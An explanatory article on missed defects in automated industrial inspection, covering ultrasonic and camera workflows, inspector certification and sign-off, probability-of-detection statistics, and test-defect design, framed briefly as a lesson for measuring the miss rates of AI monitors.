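# Missed Defects and Human Reliance in Automated Industrial Inspection, with Lessons for Monitoring AI Systems

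## How automated inspection works and who signs for the result

Automated industrial inspection uses machines to search products and equipment for defects. Factories point cameras at parts on a conveyor, airlines run electrical and ultrasonic probes over engines and airframes, and nuclear power plants send motor-driven scanners around welds in places where radiation limits how long a worker can stay. Much of this work belongs to nondestructive testing (NDT), a group of methods for examining an object without damaging it. The nuclear industry usually calls it nondestructive examination (NDE).

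A machine can move a sensor, record the signal and flag unusual parts of it. In safety-critical work, a qualified person usually still makes the final decision. The sign-off is an authorised person's recorded decision that an item is acceptable. It can be wrong because of a miss, which is a defect that the inspection should report but does not. Statisticians call a miss a false negative, and factories call it an escape. The opposite error, reporting a defect where there is none, is a false call.

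AI developers now use a similar arrangement, in which an AI monitor (software that is often itself an AI model) reads another AI system's actions or reasoning and flags what looks harmful or unauthorised. The monitor's operators also need to know how much it misses, a problem industrial inspectors have worked on for decades.

### An ultrasonic inspection from probe to report

The thick steel lid of a pressurised water reactor has 60 to 80 openings, called penetrations, through which metal tubes pass so that operators can control the reaction. Heat and pressure can crack these tubes, so plants scan each one with ultrasound while the reactor is down for maintenance. One lid yields the equivalent of about four miles of data, according to EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025). An analyst searches this data for any indications, which are signals or image features that may or may not come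 from a defect and that someone has to interpret. An indication that deserves a closer look might take up a quarter of an inch, or roughly one millionth of the record.

Ultrasound reveals a crack because sound reflects where one material meets another. The reflected fraction of the sound pressure is R = (Z₂ − Z₁) / (Z₂ + Z₁), where Z is a material's acoustic impedance, its density times the speed of sound in it. Steel has an impedance of about 46 million in standard units and air about 400, which puts R within a few hundred-thousandths of −1 (the minus sign means the wave flips over). A crack with air in it reflects virtually all the sound that hits it, and Evident, an instrument maker, says this principle makes ultrasonic flaw detection possible. The delay of the echo gives the distance to the crack. Sound travels through steel at about 5,900 metres per second, so an echo that returns after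 10 millionths of a second has travelled to a reflector about 30 millimetres away and back.

The basic display, the A-scan, plots the height of the returning echoes against time. Height is related to the size of the flaw as seen from the probe, but the relationship is complex, and *Ultrasonic flaw detection*, an introduction from the British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing, warns that reading the display takes considerable skill. A crack at a bad angle to the beam may return very little, and a strong echo may come from the edge of a good weld.

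Reactor-head scans commonly use a variant called time-of-flight diffraction, in which one probe transmits and a second receives. Software places successive A-scans side by side to form an image, and the analyst looks for the small arcs traced by crack tips. The analyst also looks for breaks in the lateral wave, the sound that travels directly from one probe to the other just under the surface, because a crack on the tube's inner surface can break it up.

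In a manual examination, one person holds the probe, watches the waveform and interprets it on the spot, rechecking any large deflection that the shape of the pipe or weld does not explain. An encoded examination divides this work. A motor drive moves the probe and an encoder records its position, so each echo in the file can be matched to a location on the component. Sanquist and Harrison (2021), in *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants*, broke the encoded job down into tasks and interviewed seven examiners about it. A lead examiner plans the scan, and a crew of two or more technicians mounts and runs the equipment. The crew first scans a short segment to check that the data are good, then records the whole area. The lead examiner later interprets the data away from the component.

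Quite a lot can go wrong before anyone interprets the scan data. One examiner told Sanquist and Harrison that crews had more than once mounted the scanner the wrong way round and scanned the weld backwards. The examiner had also seen crews enter the wrong probe angle, which is easy to notice on some systems but not on others.

The analyst's workstation shows linked views of the same piece of pipe from above, from the side, and unrolled into a flat strip, alongside the raw A-scan. To clear away clutter, the analyst sets gates, which are limits on echo height or arrival time that hide everything outside them. *Human Factors in Nondestructive Examination* (Sanquist, Morrow and colleagues, 2022) notes that a tight gate makes a small flaw easier to see, but a gate that is too tight can hide one. The analyst can also measure an indication with cursors and compare it with radiographs and earlier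 scans.

The draft aerospace personnel standard *prEN 4179* (2025), from the standards association ASD-STAN, separates the two judgements that follow. Interpretation determines whether an indication is relevant, for example whether it is a crack or just the geometry of the weld. Evaluation determines whether a relevant indication meets the acceptance criteria, which a real flaw can do if it is small enough.

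Some plants have begun to use assisted analysis, in which software marks suspect data in the recording and a qualified person then makes the final decision. The US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) described one such tool in *AI-Assisted Analysis of Ultrasonic Inspections* (2022). Someone copies the scan file to a small computer on site, which runs a trained model and produces a page of flagged regions that opens in a browser. EPRI expected this to take less than a minute. A simple version of the tool highlights a region and leaves the analyst to find what triggered the flag. A more detailed version draws a box around each indication, which requires more training data with finer labels.

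EPRI tried the simpler version on the 78 penetrations of a working US plant. The flag rate, the share of all inspected items or data that the machine passes to a person for review, was about 2%, which cut the data to review from 4.4 miles to 463 feet. Reading took about four minutes per penetration, compared with the 90 minutes EPRI Journal gives for a full reading. Most of the flags were harmless. About 56% came from weld interfaces or mechanical marks, which an inspector needs to judge, and about 13% had no identifiable cause in the tube. The plant's regular inspection vendor independently analyzed the data in the usual way and reached the same results.

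The examiner then writes the report. Sanquist, Morrow and colleagues describe this as the last of five stages of an inspection, after planning, preparation, examination and interpretation. An error in planning can go unnoticed through all the later stages. At the R.E. Ginna plant in 2008, examiners correctly followed the wrong procedure for a weld because plant staff had listed it as the wrong type in the inspection list. Reviews after the examination did not catch the error.

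### A camera inspection on a production line

A camera station does a similar job in a fraction of a second. A sensor detects a part and triggers a lamp and a camera. Software then scores the image by comparing it with a reference or running it through a neural network trained on pictures of good and bad parts. If the score crosses a threshold, an arm pushes the part off the line. Otherwise, the part goes on to packing. In many factories, a person rechecks the rejected parts at a bench.

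In this arrangement, the person can correct false calls but not misses, because parts with missed defects never reach the bench. The same holds for an ultrasonic analyst who reads only the flagged regions. On a fast line, a person typically signs for the batch or the process and never handles most of the individual parts.

ASTM's *Standard Guide for the Qualification and Control of the Assisted Defect Recognition* (2021) covers production X-ray images, but its terms fit camera inspection well enough. In assisted defect recognition, software helps an operator, who makes the decision. In automated defect recognition, software classifies the part as acceptable or rejectable with no operator involved, and ASTM cautions that this may need extra validation tests or controls. As one safeguard for assisted recognition, ASTM gives the example of a program that puts a check box beside each indication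 and will not register the inspection as complete until the operator has ticked every box. This guards against operators skipping flagged indications but doesn't help with defects the software never flagged.

### Collecting data and interpreting it

"Automated" can refer to collecting inspection data or to interpreting it. An encoded ultrasonic examination automates the collection. A motor moves the probe, but a person may still read all the data. The camera station automates the interpretation as well. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2025) reported that automated analysis already supports inspectors who check steam generators with eddy currents (small currents that a coil induces in the metal and that a flaw disturbs). For ultrasonic data, developers are currently working on tools to assist human analysts rather than replace them.

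A miss rate is hard to interpret without knowing why the defects were missed. Either the scanner never captured a usable signal, or it recorded one and the reader overlooked it. Better probes mainly help with the first problem. Recorded data can be read a second time, but manual scanning leaves no encoded record to review. In 2013, a review of old scans from the Shearon Harris nuclear plant found a 0.26-inch indication that analysts had missed the year before.

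### Hits, misses, false calls and correct passes

Every inspected item ends up in one of four groups. In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 parts, 20 are defective, so the prevalence (the share of inspected items that actually contain a defect) is 0.2%.

| | Inspection reports a defect | Inspection reports no defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect present | 12 (hits) | 8 (misses) | 20 |
| No defect present | 100 (false calls) | 9,880 (correct passes) | 9,980 |
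| Total | 112 | 9,888 | 10,000 |

The inspection classified 9,892 parts correctly, an accuracy of 98.9%, but it missed 8 of the 20 defects, a miss rate of 40%. A buyer can judge how likely a bad part is to get through only from the miss rate.

This is because the overall error rate is p × m + (1 − p) × f, where p is the prevalence, m the miss rate and f the false-call rate. When p is 0.002, misses add at most 0.2 percentage points to the error rate, however bad the system is at finding defects. A machine that passed every part without inspecting it would be 99.8% accurate, which is higher than the real system's accuracy. If one part in five were defective, the real system's accuracy would fall to about 91%, even though it would be just as good at finding defects.

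Another flattering figure is the share of passed parts that are sound, which ASTM calls the negative predictive value. Here it is 99.92%, but 99.8% of the parts were sound before inspection, so inspection only reduced the defect rate from one in 500 to one in 1,236 among passed parts. ASTM also allows results to be counted by part, image or pixel. Since nearly all pixels are defect-free, counting by pixel can make almost any software look excellent.

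The useful number is the miss rate among real defects, which depends heavily on defect size. Engineers plot the probability of detection (POD), the chance that an inspection finds a defect of a given size under stated conditions, as a curve against size. A common summary of the curve is a90/95, the upper 95% confidence bound on the defect size that the inspection finds 90% of the time. Measuring POD requires knowing where the defects are, so testers use seeded defects, which are known defects, real or simulated, that they place in the work to see whether the inspection finds them. A qualification is a formal demonstration, before use, that an inspection system can find the defects it is meant to detect.

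### Inspector levels and the signature

NDT personnel are certified at three main levels, which are much the same everywhere. In the US version, described in Inspectioneering's *SNT-TC-1A*, a Level I inspector performs specific calibrations and examinations under written instructions. A Level II sets up the equipment, interprets and evaluates the results, and reports them. A Level III establishes the techniques and interprets the codes that the others work to. Under *prEN 4179*, a draft standard for aerospace, a trainee may not accept or reject anything, and a Level 1 may do so only for specific products and only where the employer's written rules allow it. The draft also covers people who operate automatic interpretation systems, so a company that buys such software is still subject to the certification rules.

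Who certifies an inspector depends on the standard. Under ISO 9712, which the International Committee for Non-Destructive Testing (ICNDT, 2024) promotes, an independent body examines and certifies the inspector. Under the aerospace standard and SNT-TC-1A, the employer certifies the inspector. In either case, according to ICNDT, the employer has overall responsibility for the results and must authorise each person to work.

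An inspector's signature is a personal commitment. Under ICNDT's suggested code of ethics, certificate holders would sign only documents that they have personal professional knowledge of or direct supervisory control over. They would also report attempts to pressure them, and warn the client of any adverse consequences if a non-technical authority overrules their judgement. One examiner told Sanquist and Harrison about such pressure from plant managers, who stood outside the door and asked every five minutes whether the analysis was done, because the plant had to start up.

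The legal commitment can be quite narrow, and signing a US aircraft maintenance record is not a promise that the aircraft has no cracks. Under the federal rule *Content, form, and disposition of maintenance, preventive maintenance, rebuilding, and alteration records* (eCFR), the person who approves the work gives a signature, a certificate number and the kind of certificate. The signature is approval for return to service "only for the work performed". The rule excludes several classes of inspection. Similarly, a repair station may certify an article as airworthy only after an inspector has examined it, and that certification covers only the work the station did (eCFR).

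Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* states that qualified personnel and organisations remain responsible for the result when software is used. However, the software changes how much of the data the signer has read. An analyst who reads 463 feet of flagged data and signs for 4.4 miles has seen 2% of the record and is relying on the software for the rest. The analysts at the Ringhals plant in Sweden, which brought in such a tool in 2025, were uneasy enough about this that they began by reading all the data anyway.

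Trust calibration means matching how much people rely on a system to how reliable it is in the case at hand. Misuse is accepting a machine's wrong output, as when an analyst passes a cracked tube because the software didn't flag it. Disuse is rejecting a machine's correct output, as when the software flags a real crack and the analyst, after a long run of flags that proved harmless, dismisses it as weld noise. In both examples, the cracked tube goes back into service. Experimenters have measured both misuse and disuse in people who work with automated aids.

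## Estimating the miss rate from known defects

Service records are a poor guide to an inspection's miss rate, because a crack that everyone overlooks leaves no entry until someone finds it or the part breaks. Analysts can take a crack found this year, estimate its size at earlier inspections and count those inspections as misses. *Review of Literature for Model Assisted Probability of Detection* (Meyer, Lareau and colleagues, 2014) points out that this approach leaves out cracks nobody has found yet, which makes the inspection look better than it is, and that many components have no earlier records or no data on crack growth rates. For these reasons, engineers usually estimate the probability of detection (POD) from seeded defects.

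### Running a POD study

The usual reference for such studies is the US Department of Defense's non-binding handbook *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), better known as MIL-HDBK-1823A. It defines the aim of a study as determining the largest crack the system can miss, which is much harder than determining the smallest crack it can find. An inspector may find one tiny crack by luck and still miss larger ones.

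The engineers first make test pieces that match the real part in alloy, shape and surface finish, and put defects of known size in them. The Department of Defense recommends at least 60 defective sites if the inspection records only a hit or miss, and at least 40 if the instrument gives a graded signal. It says that 120 hit/miss sites give a noticeably more precise result. Most of the cracks should be of sizes where detection is uncertain, because a crack that every inspector finds, or that none of them finds, adds little information. Manufactured defects may not behave like natural ones, which is a separate problem.

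The specimens also need clean sites, at least three times as many as defective ones. In their guidance for NASA, *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*, Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021) point out that without clean sites an inspector could get a perfect score by reporting a defect everywhere.

The inspectors then examine the specimens without knowing which sites contain defects. They should be chosen at random from the people who will do the job, since a trial of only the best inspector wouldn't show how well the others perform. They follow the normal written procedure at the normal workplace, in a random order, while a monitor keeps a log. The specimens have to stay unfamiliar, because an inspector who remembers where the cracks are can report them without detecting them.

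The analyst then fits a curve of POD against size to the hits and misses and adds a lower confidence bound. The plot gives a90, the size at which the fitted curve reaches 90%, and a90/95, the size at which the lower bound reaches 90%.

### Fitting a curve to hits and misses

In early studies, engineers divided the number of cracks found by the number present. This gave one figure for all sizes, so they began sorting the cracks into size groups and calculating a fraction for each. The groups had to be wide to contain enough cracks for a reliable fraction, but wide groups obscured how detection varied with size. Fitting a smooth curve avoids this trade-off because every crack helps determine the whole curve.

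A common choice is the binary regression model

POD(x) = Φ((x − μ) / σ)

where x is the size of the defect (or its logarithm) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The parameter μ is the size at which POD is 50%. The parameter σ sets how gradually the curve rises: POD is about 16% at μ − σ and 84% at μ + σ. An ideal inspection would have a σ of zero, ignoring everything below a critical size and finding everything above it. Since Φ reaches 0.9 at 1.28, a90 = μ + 1.28σ. With μ = 2.0 mm and σ = 0.5 mm, a90 is 2.64 mm.

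The parameters also have a physical meaning, explained in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (Xia, Meeker and colleagues, 2026). On any particular inspection, the inspector finds a defect if it is at least as large as some threshold size. This threshold varies from one inspection to the next, with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

Software chooses μ and σ by maximum likelihood, which means finding the pair of values that makes the observed results most probable. Suppose an inspector misses a 1.5 mm crack and finds cracks of 1.8 mm and 2.5 mm. If μ is 2.0 and σ is 0.5, the probabilities of these three results are 0.84, 0.34 and 0.84, and their product is 0.24. Lowering μ to 1.65 gives 0.62, 0.62 and 0.96, with a product of 0.36, so the second curve fits the data better. Real studies use the same method with 60 or more results.

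Many other pairs of μ and σ fit the data almost as well. The software collects all the pairs whose likelihood is not too far below the maximum and computes the curve for each. The lower edge of this set of curves is the confidence bound. The best estimate of a90 is too small in about half of all studies, whereas a90/95 should be larger than the true a90 in 95% of similar studies.

A large a90/95 can therefore mean a poor inspection or just a small study. Statistical Engineering's *How hit/miss models work*, from the website of the statistician who wrote the handbook's software, repeatedly draws 60 hit/miss results from the same true curve and fits a new curve to each sample. The fitted curves differ visibly by chance alone.

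### Using the strength of the signal

Some instruments produce a number for each defect, such as a voltage or the height of an echo. Engineers write the size of the defect as a and the measured signal as â ("a-hat"), and call the method "â versus a". The analyst plots signal against size and fits a straight line:

â = β₀ + β₁a + ε

Here β₀ is the intercept, β₁ is the increase in signal per unit of size, and ε is random scatter with standard deviation τ. Either axis can be logarithmic if that makes the points fall on a straight line. The inspection counts as a hit when the signal exceeds a decision threshold, â_dec. POD is therefore the probability that a defect of size a produces a signal above the threshold:

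POD(a) = P(â > â_dec) = Φ((β₀ + β₁a − â_dec) / τ)

This is the same S-shaped curve as before, with μ = (â_dec − β₀) / β₁ and σ = τ / β₁. If the signal starts at zero, grows by 100 units per millimetre and has a scatter of 40 units, a threshold of 200 gives μ = 2.0 mm, σ = 0.4 mm and an a90 of 2.51 mm. Raising the threshold to 250 shifts the curve 0.5 mm to the right.

The threshold also determines how often background noise causes a false call. In one worked example in the Department of Defense handbook, an estimated 11% of the noise exceeded the threshold, based on only eight readings. Data from three more tests lowered the estimate to about 7%. Both rates are too high for a useful inspection, according to the handbook.

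ASTM's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for â Versus a Data* applies where the instrument's initial response is a continuous measurement, as in eddy current testing. It requires the scatter in the signal to be normally distributed and equally wide at all defect sizes. Signals too weak to distinguish from noise or too strong for the instrument's range need a special form of regression because their true values are unknown. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* applies where the initial response is yes or no, as with fluorescent penetrant, a dye that seeps into surface cracks and glows under ultraviolet light. Both practices require accurate measurements of defect size.

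Signal data are more informative than hit/miss data, which is why 40 defects can be enough. A signal just below the threshold and one far below it are both misses, but the first shows that a slightly larger crack would probably have been a hit. The signal method works less well when a person interprets the display, because people do not apply a fixed threshold. Meyer and colleagues describe one study that dealt with this by treating the threshold as a random variable. Hit/miss data more directly measure the decisions of an analyst looking at an image.

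### When a test finds every defect

Making 60 cracks of graded sizes is expensive, and sometimes inspectors only need to know whether an inspection can find cracks of one size. Koshti and colleagues describe two methods that NASA accepts for showing 90% POD with 95% confidence. One fits a curve to results from at least 40 to 60 flaws of varied sizes, and the other tests at least 29 flaws of a single target size.

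The number 29 comes from a short calculation. Suppose the true POD at the target size is p, and each of n defects is an independent trial. The chance of finding all n is pⁿ. If p were low, finding every defect would be very unlikely, so a perfect score is evidence against low values of p. The 95% lower bound is the value at which a perfect score would happen just 5% of the time:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

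| Defects tested, all found | POD supported at 95% confidence | Miss rate that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 29 | 90% | 10% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |
| 299 | 99% | 1% |

An inspection that misses a quarter of defects would still catch ten out of ten about one time in 18. When an inspection catches 28 out of 28, the 95% lower confidence bound on its detection rate is 89.9%. For larger tests with no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of defects, so supporting a miss rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 defects without a miss.

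Allowing one miss raises the number of defects needed to support 90% POD from 29 to 46. But when no misses are allowed, even a good inspection with a true POD of 95% has only a 23% chance of finding all 29 defects, so failing that test is weak evidence that an inspection is poor.

The same formula works for false calls. The Department of Defense calculates that zero false calls at 150 clean sites supports a false-call rate of no more than about 2% at 95% confidence. Its handbook also recommends at least 100 clean sites when the required rate is below 1%. Testing 100 sites can reveal a high false-call rate, but it can't show that the rate is below 1%, because zero false calls at 100 sites only supports a rate below 3%. Supporting a rate below 1% takes 299 clean sites with no false calls.

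The 29-flaw result applies to only one flaw size. ASTM warns that detecting flaws of one size with a given probability does not guarantee that the inspection will find larger ones. For example, a large but unusually tight crack may give a weaker signal than a small open one.

When engineers cannot make even 29 flaws, Koshti and colleagues propose using signal strengths. Their tables start at 10 flaws of the target size, with at least 40 measurements from clean material. The method assumes a particular shape for the distribution of signals, and NASA projects needed case-by-case approval to use it at the time of the guidebook.

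### Five inspectors and 105 simulated cracks

Xia and colleagues wanted to know how much of the variation in detection comes from the cracks and how much from the people. A physical study would have needed more than 100 cracks placed at random in welds, which they considered enormously expensive. They instead used XRSIM, a program that simulates X-ray images, to produce pictures of a weld with zero to three cracks in each, 105 in all. They measured crack size by depth. The cracks also varied in width, orientation and position, and they chose more cracks near the limit of what a person can see.

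Five inspectors examined the whole set twice, about a week apart and in a new random order each time, which gave 1,050 hit/miss results. They all used the same computer. The researchers developed a mask that moved across the image and exposed one small region at a time, to keep the inspectors' eyes from jumping between the most noticeable features. The two inexperienced inspectors did worse than the other three.

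The team had to throw out an early round of readings. An X-ray detector records about 65,000 shades of grey but a monitor shows only 256, so the display settings determine which part of the range appears on screen. At first, each inspector could adjust these settings, and they missed far more cracks than when the researchers locked the settings and repeated the test. If the researchers had kept the first round, they would have blamed the inspectors or the X-rays for misses caused by the display settings.

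The statistical model extends the idea of a detection threshold. The depth that inspector j would just detect in crack i on reading k is

Y = μ + τᵢ + δⱼ + γᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

Here τᵢ represents how hard crack i is to see for its depth (not the τ in the signal model above), and δⱼ represents how much inspector j's threshold differs from the average. The term γᵢⱼ covers any special difficulty inspector j has with crack i, and ε covers variation between repeat readings by the same inspector. The estimated average threshold μ was 33.41 microns, with a 95% interval from 26.95 to 42.47. The table gives the standard deviations of the other terms.

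| Source of variation | Estimated spread (microns) | 95% interval | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crack to crack | 14.85 | 11.34 to 20.23 | 91% |
| Inspector to inspector | 4.12 | 1.64 to 16.05 | 7% |
| Particular crack with particular inspector | 0.78 | 0.04 to 2.37 | under 1% |
| Repeat reading | 2.09 | 1.17 to 3.57 | 2% |

Independent spreads combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total spread is √(14.85² + 4.12² + 0.78² + 2.09²) = 15.57 microns. The POD for a randomly chosen crack and inspector is then Φ((x − 33.41) / 15.57), and

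a90 = 33.41 + 1.28 × 15.57 ≈ 53 microns

Using only the repeat-reading spread would give an a90 of 36 microns. That figure describes a typical inspector looking at a crack of typical difficulty, but is far too optimistic for the whole population.

Cracks of the same depth differ so much because depth is only part of what makes a crack visible on an X-ray. A tight crack produces hardly any contrast if it is turned a few degrees away from the beam. A shallow crack that is easy to see in a thin part of the weld can disappear in a thick part, and an irregular weld surface makes cracks harder to see. Many misses therefore had little to do with inspectors' attention. Better training would not help much with a crack that leaves almost no trace in the image, although a second exposure from another angle might.

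The estimate for inspectors is uncertain because it comes from only five people, and its upper limit is almost four times the central figure. If the true spread were 16 microns, a90 would rise to about 62. The cracks were also simple notches, which are easier to model than natural cracks. The researchers did check the simulator against experiments. In the example they present, simulated and measured film density agreed to within about 2% across different thicknesses of aluminium.

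### Why 400 readings are not 400 tests

If four people each read the same 100 cracks, the sample is still 100 cracks, and reporting 400 trials is a mistake. The Department of Defense explains the mistake with a barrel of red and green apples. An inspector takes out one apple and reports that it is red, and four colleagues look at the same apple and agree. Their agreement is evidence that the inspectors are consistent, but it adds no information about the proportion of red apples in the barrel.

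The spreads from the X-ray study show how large the effect can be. Imagine measuring each detection threshold directly, with 100 cracks and four inspectors who each read every crack once. The variance of the average threshold would be

14.85²/100 + 4.12²/4 + 0.78²/400 + 2.09²/400 = 6.5

Averaging the 400 readings divides the crack-to-crack variance by only 100, the number of cracks, and the inspector variance by only four, the number of inspectors. If the readings came from 400 different cracks, each read by a different inspector, the variance of the average would be 15.57²/400 = 0.6. The 400 readings estimate the average threshold about as precisely as 38 independent readings would.

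About two-thirds of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only four inspectors, so recruiting a few more would reduce it more than making extra cracks. Treating the readings as independent makes the confidence bound much too tight. Likewise, detecting one crack in all 29 readings of it does not support a 90% probability of detection for cracks of that size.

Pooling results from different kinds of part causes a similar error. In another of the Department of Defense's examples, an analyst combined real inspection data from four different disks. Treating the data as one large sample gave an a90 of 60 mils (thousandths of an inch), or about 1.5 mm, and an a90/95 of 132 mils, or about 3.4 mm. This analysis estimated the average curve precisely, but the curves for the individual disks mostly fell outside the pooled confidence bounds. When the analysis allowed for differences between disks,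 a90 stayed at 60 mils but a90/95 rose to 788 mils, or 20 mm.

### What an average POD hides

Meyer and colleagues point out that many nuclear POD studies averaged the results of several teams, which is not conservative because some teams perform below the average. They cite a proposal to report a low quantile of performance. A curve for the 0.05 quantile shows the POD that 95% of teams would reach or exceed.

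In the X-ray results, an inspector whose threshold is δ microns above average has a POD of Φ((x − 33.41 − δ) / 15.02), where 15.02 is the total spread without the inspector term. Only 5% of inspectors would have a δ above 1.645 × 4.12 = 6.8 microns. At a depth of 53 microns, where the average POD is 90%, an inspector with a δ of 6.8 microns misses about 19% of cracks, almost double the average rate. This inspector's a90 is about 59 microns.

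Differences between cracks matter even more. At the same depth of 53 microns, about 87% of possible crack-inspector pairings have a POD above 90%, another 7% have a POD below 10%, and about 6% fall in between. The average miss rate of 10% therefore comes mostly from cracks that a given inspector would miss again. This also limits how many more cracks a second reader can find. If the quantile covers cracks as well as inspectors, so that 95% of pairings must reach 90% POD, the required depth rises to about 61 microns.

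A confidence bound doesn't solve this problem, because the gap between a90 and a90/95 reflects only the limited size of the study. Testing more cracks and more inspectors shrinks that gap, but it doesn't remove the difference between an average inspector and a weak one. If a safety case depends on whichever inspector happens to be on shift, a low quantile across inspectors, with its own confidence bound, is the better number, as Xia and colleagues also suggest.

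NASA takes a related approach for routine methods, setting standard flaw sizes conservatively enough that most trained and certified inspectors should achieve at least 90% POD with 95% confidence. For more demanding inspections, the demonstration that Koshti and colleagues describe tests a specific inspector together with the method.

### How a fit goes wrong

The most common problem is having too few defects near the threshold. Small cracks are hard to make and often come out larger than intended, so specimen sets tend to contain too many large ones. Suppose an inspector misses every crack below 1 mm and finds every crack above 3 mm, and the set has nothing in between. A detection curve that jumps from 0 to 1 anywhere between 1 and 3 mm fits these results perfectly, so the fitting procedure may never converge. ASTM accepts results only if the procedure converges and the model adequately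 represents the data.

Another problem is a curve that never reaches 1. An inspector who gets distracted, or a scanner that occasionally loses contact with the surface, will miss some defects whatever their size. Statistical Engineering's *mh1823 Algorithms* warns that the standard software assumes a curve running from 0 to 1 and will still produce an answer when that is false, but a wrong one. A better model in this case is

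POD(x) = c × Φ((x − μ) / σ)

where c is the highest POD that the inspection ever reaches. If random lapses cause one miss in eight, c is 0.875 and a90 does not exist, because no defect is large enough for a 90% chance of detection. The standard model will usually report an a90 anyway.

Checking for a ceiling requires many large defects, which conflicts with the advice to concentrate on sizes near the threshold. If an inspector finds all 20 large cracks in a study, the zero-miss formula supports a POD of only 86% for large cracks. The smooth curve fitted to the same data may show 99.9% for them, but most of that confidence comes from the curve's assumed shape. The purpose is to find the largest crack that an inspection can miss, which justifies including more large cracks than the fit needs.

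The curve can also level off above zero for small defects, when noise leads inspectors to report many that they have not really detected. A symmetric model stretches to fit these chance hits, which lowers its estimated detection rate for large defects. The Department of Defense describes inspectors whose calculated a90 was more than an inch, although they had found all 12 flaws larger than about 0.15 inches. Errors in measuring defect size also distort the result by making the fitted relationship between signal and size flatter than the real one.

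Adding parameters can correct a poor fit, but a model with too many also fits the random scatter in the data. Its curve may then bend wildly between data points, or it may even produce a negative a90. To test whether a floor parameter is justified, the Department of Defense compares the fit with and without it. Twice the improvement in log-likelihood should exceed 3.84, the chi-square value for one degree of freedom at the usual 5% level.

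Even two reasonable models can give different estimates. In one of the handbook's examples, the same hit/miss data gave an a90/95 of 0.197 inches when the model used size and 0.211 inches when it used the logarithm of size, a difference of 7%. The handbook advises analysts not to try different settings until they get the smallest a90/95, and to use the same settings for similar sets of data.

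## Choosing test defects that resemble real ones

A measured miss rate holds only for defects like those in the test. Its confidence bound accounts for the limited number of defects tested, but not for how they differ from real ones. If every crack in a trial is wide open and faces the probe, testing a thousand more like them will tighten the bound without showing how often the inspection misses tight, tilted cracks.

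### Where test defects come from

The cheapest test defect is a slot, which a technician cuts with a saw or erodes with electric sparks. Its size is easy to control, but it is open and straight and reflects sound cleanly. The faces of a real crack can be rough and pressed together, so a trial on slots tends to overstate how well an inspection finds cracks.

*NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2023) recommends grown cracks instead, because they vary from one to the next as real ones do. To grow one, a technician repeatedly loads a notched piece of metal until a crack grows from the notch. The method of loading matters, since bending tends to leave cracks open and pulling can leave them tightly closed. Specimens are a main cost of a probability-of-detection (POD) study, and engineers commonly cut them open afterwards to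 measure the cracks, so they can't be reused.

Cracks from retired parts are the most realistic test defects, but few have an independently measured size. Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* that cracks from nuclear plants may also be contaminated. Like service records, a collection of cracks from retired parts leaves out those that nobody found.

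Software can produce test signals without new metal specimens. One approach calculates the echo from the physics of sound. *Machine Learning-Based Ultrasonic Weld Characterization* (Tempelman, Wachtor and Flynn, 2025) notes that high-fidelity simulations, like specimens, are hard to prepare. The other approach makes "virtual flaws" from scans of real ones. Virkkunen and colleagues scanned a real crack, isolated its signal by comparing the scan point by point with a clean area, and pasted that signal into clean data elsewhere. They also weakened the signal to represent smaller cracks, assuming that its strength matters most for detection.

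| Source | Cost | Realism | What it tends to overstate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw cuts and machined notches | Low | Low | Detection of tight or rough cracks |
| Grown fatigue cracks | High | Good, if the loading and surface match service | Detection, if the cracks are too open |
| Cracks from retired parts | High, with few available | Highest | Detection of the kinds that inspectors usually miss |
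| Simulated signals | Low per signal once the model exists | Depends on the model | Detection in noisy or irregular material |
| Real signals copied into clean data | Low per copy | Good for the cracks copied | The variety of cracks tested |

### NASA's standard flaw sizes

Structural analysts at NASA assume that a part has a crack of the standard size in the worst possible place, then calculate whether the part will survive. Most certified inspectors should find a crack of that size. *A Survey of NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) traces the standard sizes for penetrant and X-ray inspection to a 1973 study by C. R. Bishop for the Space Shuttle. Bishop had five to seven inspectors per method examine 420 fatigue cracks in 164 aluminium panels. The goal was to find the crack size at which 95% of inspectors would achieve a 90% probability of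 detection (POD) with 95% confidence.

The cracks were real fatigue cracks, but the fabricators had etched the panels with chemicals before the inspections. On the more heavily etched panels, many cracks were visible up close without an instrument. Inspectors have to etch a part before using penetrant, but not before using X-rays or eddy currents, and etching improved the results of those two methods as well. The study also had no panels without cracks, so it could not measure false calls.

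The statistical method also made the results more optimistic. Bishop sorted the cracks by size, looked for a long run of them with few enough misses to support 90% POD, and reported the smallest crack in the run as detectable. If an inspector found 8 of 10 small cracks and all of 51 large ones, the two misses in 61 would be just few enough to support 90% POD at 95% confidence. The method could therefore credit the inspector with 90% POD on small cracks after the inspector had found only 80% of them. For one eddy current inspector, the run included cracks from 0.43 mm to 4.5 mm deep. In 9 of the 24 individual analyses, no run qualified and Bishop had to extrapolate.

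Parker and colleagues reanalysed the same data with modern curve fitting.

| Method | Measure of size | Bishop, 1973 | Reanalysis, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | Depth as a share of thickness | 70% | 83% |
| Ultrasonic | Area of crack face | 4.6 mm² | 11.9 mm² |
| Eddy current | Depth | 0.97 mm | 1.45 mm |
| Penetrant | Area of crack face | 6.2 mm² | 5.6 mm² |

Bishop's penetrant figure agreed with the reanalysis only by luck, because he had made a mistake with a square root and the correct arithmetic would have given 2.6 mm². Even the new figures may be too small, because the reanalysis left out one penetrant inspector and one eddy current inspector whose results were much worse than their colleagues', and because no reanalysis can correct for the etching.

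NASA has used the standard sizes for nearly 50 years without a known failure that it could attribute to them. The Shuttle plan weakens this evidence because it required a part to last four lifetimes with the assumed crack in it. A part with that much margin may survive a larger crack that inspectors missed.

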